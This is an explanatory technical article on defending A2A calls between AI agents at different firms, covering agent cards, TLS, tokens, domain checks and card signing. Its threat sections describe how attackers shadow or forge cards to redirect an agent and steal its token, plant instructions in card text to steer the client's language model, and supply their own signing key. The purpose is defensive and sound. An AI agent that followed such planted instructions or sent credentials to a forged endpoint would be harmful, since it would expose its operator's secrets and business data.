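# Defending calls between AI agents in different organisations: domain checks, mutual TLS and allowlists

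## How an agent calls another organisation's agent, and what can be faked

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by choosing its own steps and calling other software to perform them. Many agents work only with the systems of the company that runs them, but others pass work to agents at other companies. For example, a purchasing agent might ask a haulier's agent for a price and then book, often with no person watching the exchange. Before the first message goes out, the calling company needs to decide whether its agent should deal with the other company at all, and to check that the message will reach that company and not an impostor.

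Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for calls between agents in different organisations. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026). A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced the project's move to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. That foundation also houses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to call tools and data sources. With A2A, an agent calls another agent. The caller sees a description, a task number and a series of status updates, but it cannot inspect the other agent's model, tools or instructions. Its trust therefore has to depend on knowing whose agent it has reached.

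In this example, a manufacturer at buyer.example uses a purchasing agent to get a price for moving twelve pallets. A haulage firm at carrier.example runs a freight agent that gives quotes. Both firms are fictional, since nobody can register a domain ending in .example. The purchasing agent sends the task over the internet to the freight agent, which makes the purchasing agent the client agent and the freight agent the remote agent.

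### The steps of a call

The client agent starts with the freight agent's card. An agent card is a JSON document (structured text that a program can parse) in which a remote agent states its name, skills, addresses and authentication requirements. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives three ways to find one. The client can try a fixed "well-known" address on the freight firm's domain, here `https://carrier.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`. It can query a registry, a catalogue of cards kept by a third party. Or an engineer at the buyer can configure the card or its address by hand.

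The choice of discovery method determines whom the buyer relies on. With the well-known address, the card comes from whoever controls the web server at carrier.example, so the buyer only has to get the domain right. With a registry, the buyer depends on how carefully the operator vets entries, and the protocol doesn't help with that. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A*, an older page of the project's documentation, puts registration outside A2A's scope and notes that A2A defines no standard interface for querying a registry. With manual configuration, the buyer depends on the engineer's source for the address, and the configuration goes out of date when the carrier changes something.

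The freight agent's card might look like this, with several compulsory fields left out:

```json
{
  "name": "Carrier Freight Quotes",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Carrier Haulage",
    "url": "https://carrier.example"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://agents.carrier.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "securitySchemes": {
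    "partners": {
      "oauth2SecurityScheme": {
        "flows": {
          "clientCredentials": {
            "tokenUrl": "https://login.carrier.example/token",
            "scopes": { "quote": "Ask for freight quotes" }
          }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The client sends tasks to the service URLs listed under `supportedInterfaces`. The publisher lists them in order of preference, and the client must use the first one whose transport it supports. An attacker therefore only has to insert one entry at the top of the list to redirect the traffic. The `provider` block doesn't prove which organisation provides the agent, because anyone can enter "Carrier Haulage" there.

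The card's `securitySchemes` field specifies how a caller must authenticate (prove its identity). The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows an API key (a fixed secret string), standard HTTP authentication, OAuth 2.0 (a framework in which a separate server issues tokens), OpenID Connect (an identity layer on top of OAuth) and mutual TLS, in which the caller presents a certificate. The freight agent uses OAuth. Its `tokenUrl` is as risky to trust as the service URL, because the buyer's agent sends its long-term secret there. If the client takes the address straight from the card, an attacker who forges the card can collect the secret before the client sends any task.

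The two companies arrange the credential outside the A2A protocol, by whatever method they choose. In the freight case, somebody at the carrier would open an account for the buyer and hand over an identifier and a secret, which the buyer's agent later exchanges for a token at the token address. This is probably the only point in the process when people at the two firms are in contact, so it is the natural time to exchange the correct domain, or a key, by a route that an attacker on the internet does not control.

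The client agent then sends the task. It posts a message to the service URL over HTTPS, with the protocol version and the token in the headers. The body contains the request, in this case for a quote to move twelve pallets from Rotterdam to Lyon, with collection on Friday. The freight agent may answer immediately with a plain message. For longer work, it returns a task, which has an identifier, a state and eventually one or more results, which A2A calls artifacts. By default, the call waits until the task ends or needs input or authorisation to continue. If the job is slow, the client can instead check back at intervals, hold a stream open, or register a webhook, which is a client address where the remote agent posts updates.

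More addresses can enter the exchange after the client has made any checks on the card. An artifact can contain a link to a file on another host. A webhook reverses the direction of the call, so the carrier's server connects to an address that the buyer chose. The specification warns that this can lead to server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker tricks a server into sending a request to an address the attacker chose, such as a machine inside the server's own network. Once a client has authenticated, it can also request an extended card, a complete second card that it should use in place of the public one for the rest of the session. A client that checked only the service URLs in the public card may therefore go on to use others that it never checked.

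### How many agents publish a card

Far more organisations support A2A than have been shown to run it publicly. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporters in April and production deployments in several industries, but a supporter may not run an agent that outsiders can reach. In November, Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reported that 5 of 22 AI firms used the protocol.

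The most direct count of public cards comes from APIs.io, a catalogue of companies that offer programming interfaces. In September 2026, its page *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* listed 421 providers with a card and a total of 2,667 skills. It graded 258 of the cards as conformant with version 1.0 and failed 124 on their structure. Another 36 were still at the old address, `agent.json`, which version 1.0 clients do not check.

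The figure of 258 is doubtful because the grading counted `supportedInterfaces` as a fault, on the ground that the specification has `additionalInterfaces`. Version 1.0 requires `supportedInterfaces`, so some correct version 1.0 cards are probably among the failures. Many of the cards that passed declare version 0.3, so the "conformant" group mixes old and new versions. Software also differs in which cards it accepts. In October the site reported, in *The A2A CLI turns any script into an agent* (2026), that the A2A command-line tool had refused the site's own card.

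In November, *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish* (Lane, 2026) cited a newer figure of 934 conformant cards, probably from the same catalogue. That is more than three times the September number. Growth, a change in the grading, or both may explain the increase.

Many of these cards lead to very little. Most of the companies Lane had compared by the time of *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* (2026) published a card from their documentation host, with one generic skill. But the catalogue also contains agents that sell things. Sirenic lists 116 skills, most of them lookups in French and other European company registers at a price per call, and Coin Railz offers 80 pay-per-call services. A purchasing agent that searches the catalogue will find sellers its owner has never dealt with.

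### What TLS, certificates and tokens establish

HTTPS is ordinary web traffic sent over TLS (Transport Layer Security). TLS encrypts data between two machines and lets them detect any alteration in transit. It also lets the client check the server's identity. When the buyer's agent connects to agents.carrier.example, the server sends a certificate, which binds a public key to one or more names, and proves that it holds the matching private key. A certificate authority (CA) signed that certificate after checking at least that the applicant controlled those names.

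The client then makes its own checks. The CA's signature must lead back to a trust anchor, a CA certificate or key that the client's side decided in advance to accept. Most people accept the list that came with their operating system or browser. The certificate must also be within its validity period, and a name in it must match the host name in the URL the client set out to reach.

A CA's domain check establishes only that the applicant controls the name. Whoever registers carrier-quotes.example can get a valid certificate for it, often free and within minutes, and the CA does not check whether the applicant is really a carrier. A second weakness matters more for agents than for people using browsers. The client compares the certificate with the URL it already has, so if that URL came from a forged agent card, the forger's own server passes the check.

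Ordinary TLS doesn't authenticate the caller, so the carrier can't reliably tell from the connection who is asking for a quote. With mutual TLS, the client also proves its identity with a certificate. Most web services instead identify callers at the application layer, by a token in each request. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it. A sender-constrained token works only for a caller who also proves possession of a particular private key, so a thief who copies the token from a log file can't use it without the key.

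### Where an attacker can stand

What an attacker can fake depends on what the attacker controls. The easiest thing to control is a look-alike domain. An attacker registers carrier-quotes.example, publishes a card there with the haulier's name and logo, and waits for a client agent to find it through a registry or a search. The certificate is valid for the domain, and the service URL is on the same domain as the card. A signature lets a client detect changes to a card, but the attacker can sign the card with their own key. All these checks pass because they only compare parts of the attacker's set-up with each other. To detect the fraud, the buyer must know from another source that the haulier's real domain is carrier.example.

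An attacker gets further by altering or replacing the real firm's card, perhaps through a registry entry with a weak password or a vulnerability in the content system behind carrier.example's website. Ghumare relays a description of this attack, called shadowing, from the security company Palo Alto Networks. The fake card copies a trusted one and changes only the endpoint URL. The buyer's agent connects to the attacker's server, finds a valid certificate for that server, and sends the request with its bearer token. The attacker then has the shipment details and a token that may work at the real carrier. Web caching can prolong the damage because clients may keep the fake card for some time, even after the carrier has repaired the original.

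An attacker can also put instructions in a card's text. Client agents commonly pass a card's descriptions and sample prompts to their language model, which decides whether the remote agent suits the task, so these instructions may steer the model. Ghumare's guide calls this context poisoning. The attacker could be the owner of a look-alike domain or someone who has tampered with a genuine card.

An attacker who controls the network, or the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates host names into numerical addresses, can get between two honest parties. The card and the service URL are correct, but the connection goes to the wrong machine. Certificate checking is designed to catch this. An attacker who has only corrupted the buyer's DNS lookups cannot produce a certificate for agents.carrier.example, so a client that checks will end the connection. But if the attacker has taken over the carrier's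 own DNS records, they can obtain a real certificate, because CAs commonly test control of a name by asking the applicant to publish something in DNS or on the website.

An attacker with a stolen credential can instead call the carrier and pose as the buyer, asking for the buyer's negotiated rates, reading its past tasks and perhaps making bookings at its expense. The buyer's checks on cards and domains don't help, because the buyer takes no part in the call. A2A requires only remote agents to publish a card, so the carrier identifies its caller by the credential alone. Tokens leak through logs and misconfigured servers, and they can also leak through chains of agents. If a remote agent needs further authorisation during a task, it can ask its client, which can pass the request to its own client. The specification recommends delivering the resulting credentials outside the A2A messages, because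 otherwise every agent in the chain can read them.

In the last position, the attacker has compromised a genuine partner. They have broken into the carrier's systems and control the freight agent, or have planted instructions that the agent follows. A dishonest employee at the carrier would be in much the same position. Identity checks cannot detect this, because the agent has the right domain, the right certificate and valid keys. The buyer can then protect itself only by limiting what its own agent can send and do.

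These positions can also be combined. An attacker who uses a look-alike domain to trick a client agent into presenting a bearer token then also holds a stolen credential.

### What A2A version 1.0 requires

The specification uses capitalised keywords with fixed meanings. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD allows exceptions for good reason, and MAY leaves the choice open. On the points that bear on these attacks, it requires the following:

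| Point | Level | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Use HTTPS (or TLS, for the gRPC transport) in production | MUST | both sides |
| Authenticate every request by the scheme the card declares | MUST | remote agent |
| Check the server's certificate against trusted CAs | SHOULD | client agent |
| Verify at least one signature before trusting a card | SHOULD | client agent |
| Sign the card | MAY | publisher of the card |
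| Match the service URL to the card domain | no rule found | nobody |

The gap between the first row and the certificate row is odd. Encryption without a certificate check stops an attacker who only listens, but not one who can redirect the connection and become the other end of it. Most HTTPS libraries check certificates by default, so the weakness appears mainly where a developer turned checking off to get a test server working and forgot to turn it back on.

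The authentication rule is weaker than the word MUST suggests, because it covers only the requirements that the agent itself has declared, and `securitySchemes` is an optional field. An agent that declares no scheme can answer every caller and still arguably satisfy the rule. The owner of a public price list may want this. The sample JavaScript server that Ghumare reproduces also starts with no authentication, which is fine for a demonstration but a bad setting to copy into production.

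According to the two rows on signing, publishers don't have to sign their cards, but clients should verify a signature before trusting a card. A client that follows this advice strictly will therefore reject every unsigned card.

The sections on authentication, discovery and security in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* contain no rule that the service URL must belong to the card domain, the domain from which the client fetched the card. The specification's definition of the service URL requires only a valid absolute HTTPS address in production, and Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference page repeats that wording. In one of the specification's worked examples, a client fetches the card from example.com and then calls agent.example.com. These hosts share a registrable domain, the part of a host name that one party registers and controls, but the example does not make this a requirement.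 A card at carrier.example can name a service URL on any other domain and still be valid.

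## Checking that the card's domain matches the service URL

A client agent fetches a card from one address, then sends work to the service URL listed in the card. Comparing the domains of the two addresses is the client's simplest defence, because it needs no keys and no help from the carrier. If the buyer's agent fetched the card from carrier.example and the card lists a service URL at agents.carrier.example, one firm very probably runs both. If the card lists an address at quotes.test instead, the agent should stop before it sends a task or a token. The discovery and security rules in A2A version 1.0 don't include this check, so developers have to add it to the client themselves.

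### Shadowing: a copied card with a new address

Comparing the two domains defends against shadowing, in which a copied card sends the client to the attacker's endpoint. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, by Fu, Chen and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks, shows a malicious copy in which the attacker has slightly reworded the skills too. It also describes compromised servers whose cards give false addresses for the service or its documentation.

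At least one experiment has produced this redirection. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe a conference paper of the same year by Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar, *Agent Card Poisoning*. By their account, it showed in a controlled testbed that manipulated cards can send orchestrators (client agents that hand out work to others) to endpoints an attacker controls, and it evaluated ways of detecting such cards. A testbed result like this shows that client software will follow an altered address, but it doesn't measure how often attackers try this against real companies.

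The comparison helps only if the attacker puts the copy on a different domain. Suppose the attacker has found a hole in the content system behind carrier.example and can edit files there, but cannot run a program. The altered card has to name a server somewhere else, so the client can detect the mismatch. An attacker with full control of the carrier's web server can answer tasks at carrier.example itself, so there is no mismatch to detect.

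The comparison also misses a look-alike domain that hosts both the card and the service. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, counts this as shadowing, a term it also applies to rogue cards that imitate real agents through similar names or skills. A product said to stop shadowing may therefore stop only altered cards, not imitations.

### The comparison, step by step

1. Fetch the card, and record both the host the client asked for and the host that finally served the card. If a redirect has taken the client to another registrable domain, treat that as a mismatch.
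2. Collect every address in the card that the client might contact. These are each entry in `supportedInterfaces`, the token address, the OpenID Connect address and, in older cards, the top-level `url` field.
3. Parse each address with the same parser that the client will use to connect.
4. Normalise the host name. Convert it to lower case and to its ASCII form, remove any final dot, and fill in the default port where the address gives none.
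5. Compare the result with the host that served the card, at the chosen level of strictness.
6. Accept the address, refuse it, or hold the task and ask a person.

In outline, the code for one address looks like this:

```python
def check(raw, card, level, approved_links):
    # card is the parsed URL that finally served the card
    url = parse(raw if "://" in raw else "https://" + raw)
    if url.scheme != "https" or url.username or url.password:
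        return "refuse"
    match = {
        "origin": (url.host, url.port) == (card.host, card.port),
        "host":   url.host == card.host,
        "domain": registrable(url.host) == registrable(card.host),
    }[level]
    if match or (card.host, url.host) in approved_links:
        return "accept"
    return "escalate"
```

Without the redirect rule in step 1, an attacker who could make carrier.example redirect the card request to evil.test could put both the card and its service URL on evil.test, and the client would find that their domains match.

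The second line of the function handles gRPC, one of the three transports that A2A supports. Ghumare notes that gRPC addresses in the specification are a bare host name and port, without `https://`. Given `agents.carrier.example:443`, many URL parsers take everything before the colon as the scheme and find no host. If the code then skips the comparison, an attacker can bypass the check by listing a gRPC address, so a missing host should count as a failure.

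Card versions cause a similar problem. A version 0.3 card had a single `url`, which version 1.0 replaced with the list of interfaces. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, reported that 8 of the 65 providers whose cards he found in July had no `url`. He counted this as a defect, though some may have been following version 1.0. A checker that looks only at `url` will find no address to check in such cards. If a card contains both fields, the checker may approve one address while the client uses another.

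Step 3 requires using the client's own parser because parsers read malformed addresses differently. In `https://evil.test\@carrier.example/`, browsers and the libraries that follow their rules treat the backslash as a slash and connect to evil.test. Some other parsers treat everything before the @ sign as a user name and return carrier.example as the host. If the checking code uses the second kind of parser and the connecting code uses the first, the check approves carrier.example but the client connects to evil.test.

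When one entry in the list fails, rejecting the whole card is safer than dropping that entry and using the next. An honest publisher has little reason to list a stranger's server, so the bad entry suggests that somebody has edited the card. The same person may have edited the descriptions that the client's language model reads. The client should repeat the check whenever it fetches the card again, and run it on the extended card that it can request after authenticating.

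If nobody is available to handle an escalation, the call should end. Otherwise, an engineer can phone a known contact at the carrier, confirm that the second address is genuine, and add the pair to `approved_links`.

### How strict to be

The strictest level is same origin, a rule borrowed from web browsers that requires the scheme, host and port to be identical. A same-host rule ignores the port. The difference seldom matters on a public server, where a person who can open a second port usually controls the machine, but it can matter on a shared one. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenters copied an air-ticketing agent's card and gave the copy a URL on another port of the same computer. GPT-4o and Gemini Pro then had to choose between the available cards for 106 ticket-booking tasks. A same-origin rule would separate the copy from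 the original, but a same-host rule would treat them as one party.

Both levels reject the fictional carrier's own card, because the card is at carrier.example and the service is at agents.carrier.example. Real publishers also put the card and the service on different hosts. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* uses the site's own card as a worked example. That card is on the main domain, and its endpoint is on mcp.specification.website.

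The next level accepts any host with the same registrable domain. Clients usually find that domain with the Public Suffix List, a public file maintained by volunteers with Mozilla's support. It lists the endings under which separate parties can obtain names, such as com and co.uk. The client finds the longest ending on the list that matches the host and adds the part before it, so agents.carrier.co.uk gives carrier.co.uk. Comparing only the last two parts of each name would treat thousands of unrelated British companies as one, because their names all end in co.uk. An IP address has no registrable domain, so the function should return the whole address. If it returned an empty value, any two IP addresses would match. The client also needs to update its copy of the list from time to time.

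The loosest level that still offers protection accepts a service URL on a different domain if an explicit link connects that domain to the card's. The link must be stored somewhere an attacker who edited the card could not also have edited. An entry in the buyer's own configuration meets that condition. A DNS record at carrier.example that names the outside host might also meet it, provided the carrier manages its DNS separately from its website.

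A statement on the outside host does not meet the condition, because an attacker who has changed the card to point to evil.test can also publish a file there that names carrier.example as its partner. Such a file does, however, let the operator of a service disown cards that name its server without permission.

For most calls between companies, it is sensible to require service URLs to share the card's registrable domain, and to require an explicit link for everything else. Token and OpenID addresses need their own approved links because many companies use an outside identity provider, and a wrong entry for either address can expose a long-term secret. A signed card may also give an address for the signing key, but a matching domain isn't enough to trust the key found there.

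### Six service URLs

Suppose the buyer's agent has fetched a card from carrier.example. The table shows how the check treats six service URLs the card might contain. The endings .example and .test are reserved, so all the names are fictional.

| Service URL | Host that the client contacts | Same host | Same registrable domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://carrier.example/a2a` | carrier.example | yes | yes |
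| `https://agents.carrier.example/a2a` | agents.carrier.example | no | yes |
| `https://carrier.example.quotes.test/a2a` | carrier.example.quotes.test | no | no, it is quotes.test |
| `https://notcarrier.example/a2a` | notcarrier.example | no | no, it is notcarrier.example |
| `https://carrier.example@evil.test/a2a` | evil.test | no | no, it is evil.test |
| `https://carrier-haulage.agenthost.test/a2a` | carrier-haulage.agenthost.test | no | no, it is agenthost.test |

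If a programmer only checks that the host begins with carrier.example, the address at quotes.test will pass. Domain names get more specific from right to left, so the owner of quotes.test can put any words in front of it, including another firm's full domain.

Testing instead whether the name ends in `carrier.example` also lets in `notcarrier.example`, which anyone could register if `.example` were open for registration. The programmer can fix this by requiring either the exact name `carrier.example` or an ending of `.carrier.example`, with the dot. That works well for a partner whose domain the buyer already knows. For a card from an unfamiliar domain, the client still needs the Public Suffix List to find where the registrable part begins.

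A URL can include a user name for logging in, between the slashes and an @ sign, and the host comes after it. The address with the @ sign puts the haulier's name there, so most people will see that name, and any program that searches the raw text for carrier.example will find a match. The sample function refuses every address that contains a user name or password, since an agent card has no good reason to include one.

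The last address may be legitimate, since the haulier might rent its freight agent from a platform that gives each customer a subdomain. The client cannot distinguish the haulier's subdomain from one belonging to an attacker with an account on the same platform, so it is right to escalate.

### Names that look alike

The DNS represents international names in ASCII, the basic English character set. A part of a name that contains other letters becomes a string that starts with `xn--`. If an attacker replaces the first "a" in carrier.example with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, the name becomes `xn--crrier-3nf.example`. Software that compares the ASCII forms therefore reports a mismatch.

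The engineer who handles that mismatch may be easier to fool. If the warning displays both names in their original letters, they will read that carrier.example doesn't match carrier.example and could reasonably take this for a bug and approve the link. The warning should therefore show both names in ASCII form.

Some security tools convert look-alike letters to plain Latin ones. SECCARD, a scanner for malicious cards by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, does this to expose instructions that an attacker has disguised with odd characters. The conversion is sensible for that purpose, but it would be a mistake before a host comparison because it would turn the attacker's look-alike domain into the carrier's.

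Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested how well language models can spot manipulated addresses. They took 60 real cards that human reviewers had labelled benign and made an altered version of each, using tricks such as deceptive domains, redirects and look-alike letters. Nine models classified the altered cards. Claude Opus 4.8 caught all of them, GPT-5.5 caught 93% and Mistral Nemo, a small open model, caught 53%. GPT-5.5 also wrongly flagged one of the 60 unaltered cards. An exact comparison is better for detecting an address outside the card's domain, because it gives the same result every time and doesn't depend on whether the address looks suspicious. A model could still be useful where the address matches the card's domain but the whole domain is an imitation.

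A lookalike domain can be made with ordinary English letters and digits. *Deep Dive MCP and A2A Attack Vectors for AI Agents* contrasts finance-reporting-agent.com with finance-rep0rting-agent.com, where a zero replaces the "o" in "reporting".

### Honest cards that fail

The sample card in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is a good test of any proposed rule. Its three service URLs are at georoute-agent.example.com. The provider's website is www.examplegeoservices.com, the documentation is on another host in that domain, and the OpenID address belongs to Google. If the client fetched this card from georoute-agent.example.com, the service URLs would pass the check even at the strictest level. If the company had published the card on its main website instead, all three would fail. The Google address fails in both cases, although logging in through Google is normal.

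Comparing the service URL with the card's `provider` field, to check that both belong to the same company, wouldn't add security because nobody verifies that field. The specification's sample card and many real cards would also fail this test. For example, Elastic's *Get A2A agent card* documents a card that comes from the customer's own installation of Kibana, Elastic's web interface, but the card's `provider` field names elastic.co. The customer runs the agent, and Elastic wrote the software.

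Hosting platforms are a harder problem because the result depends on whether the platform's domain is on the Public Suffix List. Some platforms have added their domains, as GitHub has with github.io, so the client treats each customer's subdomain as a separate registrable domain. If agenthost.test were not on the list, carrier-haulage.agenthost.test and a criminal's address on the same platform would share a registrable domain, and a card from one could list a service URL on the other and pass the check. For known hosting platforms, the client should require the card and the service URL to have the same host.

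Even a same-origin check is too loose when a platform gives its customers different paths on one host. The integration-software company MuleSoft documents a gateway setting that puts agents under a tenant prefix, with a card at `/agents/finance/.well-known/agent-card.json`. If the tenants are separate companies, the buyer can't tell them apart by host name and has to compare the path as well or rely on a key.

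Gateways also cause accidental mismatches. An agent behind a proxy may have only its internal address, and its card will contain that address unless somebody corrects it. MuleSoft's agent card policy has a setting where the administrator enters the public URL when the platform cannot detect the outer proxy. A carrier that forgot to set it could publish a card that fails every buyer's check or points outsiders to a machine they can't reach.

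Cards from a registry need a different procedure because they are served from the registry's host, which will match almost none of the listed agents' service URLs. The client can take the service URL from the registry entry, fetch the card again from the well-known address on that host or its registrable domain, and run the domain check on the new copy. If any address differs between the two copies, the registry's version is out of date or somebody has altered it. This procedure confirms only that the owner of the service domain publishes the card, so an impostor who registered a domain and listed it in the registry would pass.

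### What a match proves

A match on the registrable domain is good evidence that one party controls both names. The owner of carrier.example decides who can create hosts under it, so an outsider cannot normally obtain agents.carrier.example. Most exceptions involve forgotten names. If the carrier once pointed trial.carrier.example to a rented cloud service and cancelled the service without removing the DNS record, an attacker may be able to rent the same resource and take over the name. Universities and large groups may also let many departments run their own hosts under one domain, with very different standards of care.

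The buyer can't tell from a match who that party is. Anyone can copy a card's text and serve it from their own host. Lane calls the presence of a card a signal that is impossible to fake, since the card has to come from the provider's own host, but this is true only of the card's location. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* compares agent cards to business cards, which anyone can print with the title of doctor. The problem is worse when a client searches by skill, for instance for any agent that quotes for road freight, because the client then has no expected domain to check against. A match shows only that the card and the service URL are both on carrier-quotes.example.

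### Software that makes the comparison

A buyer that wants the check will probably have to write it or look for software that includes it. Harn, a runtime written in Rust, has the check in *harn_vm/a2a/mod.rs*. It compares the host and port of the service URL with those the caller requested, and refuses the card if they differ. One test checks that a card for trusted.example that names evil.example produces an error. The only exception is for names that refer to the computer itself, such as localhost and 127.0.0.1, and the ports must still match. A redirect cannot weaken the check, because Harn compares against the host the caller requested, not the one that answered.

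Harn's version accepts no subdomains, so it would reject the fictional carrier's card, and it doesn't check token or OpenID addresses. It is written for version 0.3.0 of the protocol and rejects interfaces that declare version 1.0. It also has a small bug in how it normalises ports. It reads the caller's target as an `http://` address, so it keeps port 443, which isn't the default for HTTP. It then reads the card's `https://` address, for which 443 is the default, and drops the port. A caller who typed `carrier.example:443` would therefore get a mismatch with a legitimate card.

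In the Python sample that Ghumare reproduces, one call fetches the card and the next builds a client from it. The developer should check that the domains match after the first call and before the second, because the second call receives the card and some settings but not the address the card came from.

Carriers that test their cards with a scanner may not learn of a mismatch. Lumar's *A2A agent card* lists the checks its scanner runs on published cards. The scanner looks for unencrypted addresses, internal addresses and known test keys used for signing, among other faults, but the list doesn't include comparing the card's host with its service URLs. A same-host rule would also fail Lumar's own example of a passing card, which has a gRPC address and a login server on subdomains of recipes.example.

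The two surveys of published cards don't show how many honest cards a buyer would reject by enforcing the check. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million domains and collected 310 valid cards. Two reviewers labelled 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious, but they judged each card only by its contents, which don't include the host that served it. Lane's July survey tried 22,341 hosts, of which 20,185 answered, and graded the cards on their structure. Neither survey reports how many service URLs are on a different domain from the card, although both projects presumably have the data to work it out. A buyer can get the figure for its own partners by fetching their cards and comparing the domains before it sends them any tasks.

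## Signing the card and deciding whose key counts

The domain check relies on the client downloading the card from the carrier's own host. Many clients get it elsewhere, such as from a registry, an email, or a copy that an earlier run saved to disk. HTTPS protects the card only in transit. Once somebody has copied the card, the host that serves it no longer shows who wrote it.

A digital signature stays with the card through all this copying. The carrier computes it from the card's contents with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the contents since. AG2's *Card Signing*, a documentation page for an open-source agent framework, gives this as the reason to sign cards as well as use TLS. It also notes that anyone who can edit a card can remove an authentication requirement. The domain check would miss that edit because no address changes.

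Signing also helps whoever runs the catalogue. *Cartograph* (2026) describes a search index for tool servers in which every server has a signed description. If somebody corrupts the index, the operator can rebuild it from those descriptions. Signing 22 descriptions took under 50 milliseconds, and checking one took less than a millisecond.

### How A2A signs a card

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but programs can write the same JSON data in many ways. The documentation of *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a Rust library for A2A, notes that Rust and Python order a card's fields differently, which would be enough to break a signature. Both sides therefore need to reduce the card to one agreed form. In version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the publisher signs a card as follows:

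1. Remove the `signatures` field, since a signature cannot cover itself, and remove fields that only hold default values.
2. Put the rest in canonical form under RFC 8785, a standard that sorts the field names, fixes how to write numbers and strings, and strips out unnecessary spaces.
3. Build a protected header. It contains `alg` (the signing algorithm), `kid` (an identifier for the key), `typ` (normally `JOSE`) and, optionally, `jku` (a web address where clients can find the public key).
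4. Convert the header and the canonical card to base64url, a plain-text encoding, and join them with a full stop. Sign the result under RFC 7515, the JSON Web Signature standard.
5. Add the encoded header and the signature to the card's `signatures` list.

The specification illustrates the first two steps with a small fragment of a card:

```json
{
  "name": "Example Agent",
  "description": "",
  "capabilities": {
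    "streaming": false,
    "pushNotifications": false,
    "extensions": []
  },
  "skills": []
}
```

The canonical form is a single line:

```json
{"capabilities":{"pushNotifications":false,"streaming":false},"description":"","name":"Example Agent","skills":[]}
```

Only `extensions` has gone, because it is an empty list that the protocol doesn't require. The empty `description` and `skills` stay because they are required fields. The two `false` values stay because the publisher set them explicitly. (A real card would need at least one skill.)

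This step is easy to get wrong. The specification's summary of the signing procedure gives the rule simply as removing properties with default values, and a programmer who follows it literally will also drop the two `false` values. The opposite error can occur when software loads a card into its own data types and writes it out again with extra empty fields. Either error makes a genuine card fail verification.

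To verify a card, the client obtains the public key, makes its own canonical copy of the card and checks the signature against that copy. Suppose an attacker changes one letter of the carrier's service URL:

```text
"url":"https://agents.carrier.example/a2a"
"url":"https://agents.carrler.example/a2a"
```

One byte in the canonical card has changed from 69 to 6C in hexadecimal. The common algorithm ES256 signs a SHA-256 hash of the text, a short fingerprint that comes out completely different after any change. The old signature doesn't match the new hash, and the attacker can't make a new one without the carrier's private key. Adding spaces or reordering the fields doesn't invalidate the signature, because the canonical form stays the same.

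The signature doesn't cover the whole file. Anyone can add or delete entries in the `signatures` list without affecting the others. An entry can also have an unprotected header, which anyone can edit, so the client should ignore a key address it finds there. A client that follows the specification ignores fields it doesn't recognise, so it may drop them before it checks the signature. If it then gives its language model the original file instead of the checked copy, an attacker can add an invented field containing instructions and the signature will still pass.

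### An attacker can supply the key

The `jku` header causes the main weakness in this scheme. Whoever wrote the card chose that address, and the client reads it before it has verified anything. An attacker can use it like this:

1. Generate a new pair of keys.
2. Write a card with the haulier's name and a service URL at evil.test.
3. Set `jku` to `https://evil.test/jwks.json` and sign the card with the new private key.
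4. Publish the public key at that address and submit the card to a registry.

If the client downloads the key over HTTPS and the signature verifies, that proves only that the card's author holds the key they named.

The specification allows this because its signing rules don't restrict the host in `jku`. It tells clients to get the key through `kid` and `jku`, or from a trusted key store, and recommends HTTPS. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article from a gateway vendor, lists what the operator still has to decide: which signers to accept, where their keys come from, which algorithms to allow, and what to do when a key or card is revoked. The client should also check the `jku` address before fetching from it, since an attacker could use it for SSRF.

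With the official Python software, the developer writes the function that receives the `kid` and `jku` and chooses which key to return. The example in AG2's documentation ignores both values and always returns one known key, which is safe for a client with a single partner. A function that downloads keys from whatever URL `jku` contains is open to the attack.

### Where the key should come from

The safest public key to use is the one the carrier handed over when the two firms set up the account. Relying on that key is called pinning, and it lets the client ignore `jku`.

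A buyer with several partners has to file each key under the partner it belongs to. Looking up a key by its identifier alone is unreliable because identifiers aren't unique, and the specification's example and the Python sample in Ghumare's guide both use `key-1`. Trying every stored key on every card is worse, because a customs broker whose key is in the store could sign a card in the haulier's name and the client would accept it.

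Another option is to use `jku` but accept only addresses on the domain the buyer expects. The developer's function isn't told which partner the client means to call, so the program has to build one for each partner:

```python
def keys_for(domain):
    def find_key(kid, jku):
        url = parse(jku or "")
        if url.scheme != "https" or registrable(url.host) != domain:
            raise ValueError("untrusted key address")
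        return fetch_key(jku, kid)      # must refuse redirects
    return find_key

verify = create_signature_verifier(keys_for("carrier.example"), ["ES256"])
```

The expected domain has to come from the buyer's own records. Comparing `jku` with the card's `provider` field or service URLs achieves nothing, because the attacker wrote all of them.

This check fails if the attacker can edit files on the carrier's website. They can upload their own key, point `jku` to it and sign a false card. If the key file is on the same web server as the card, the signature gives little more protection than downloading the card again from carrier.example. Keeping the key file on a separate, better protected host and requiring that exact address helps, and an allowlist entry can record the address. Without the exact address requirement, the attacker can point `jku` to any page on carrier.example they can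 change.

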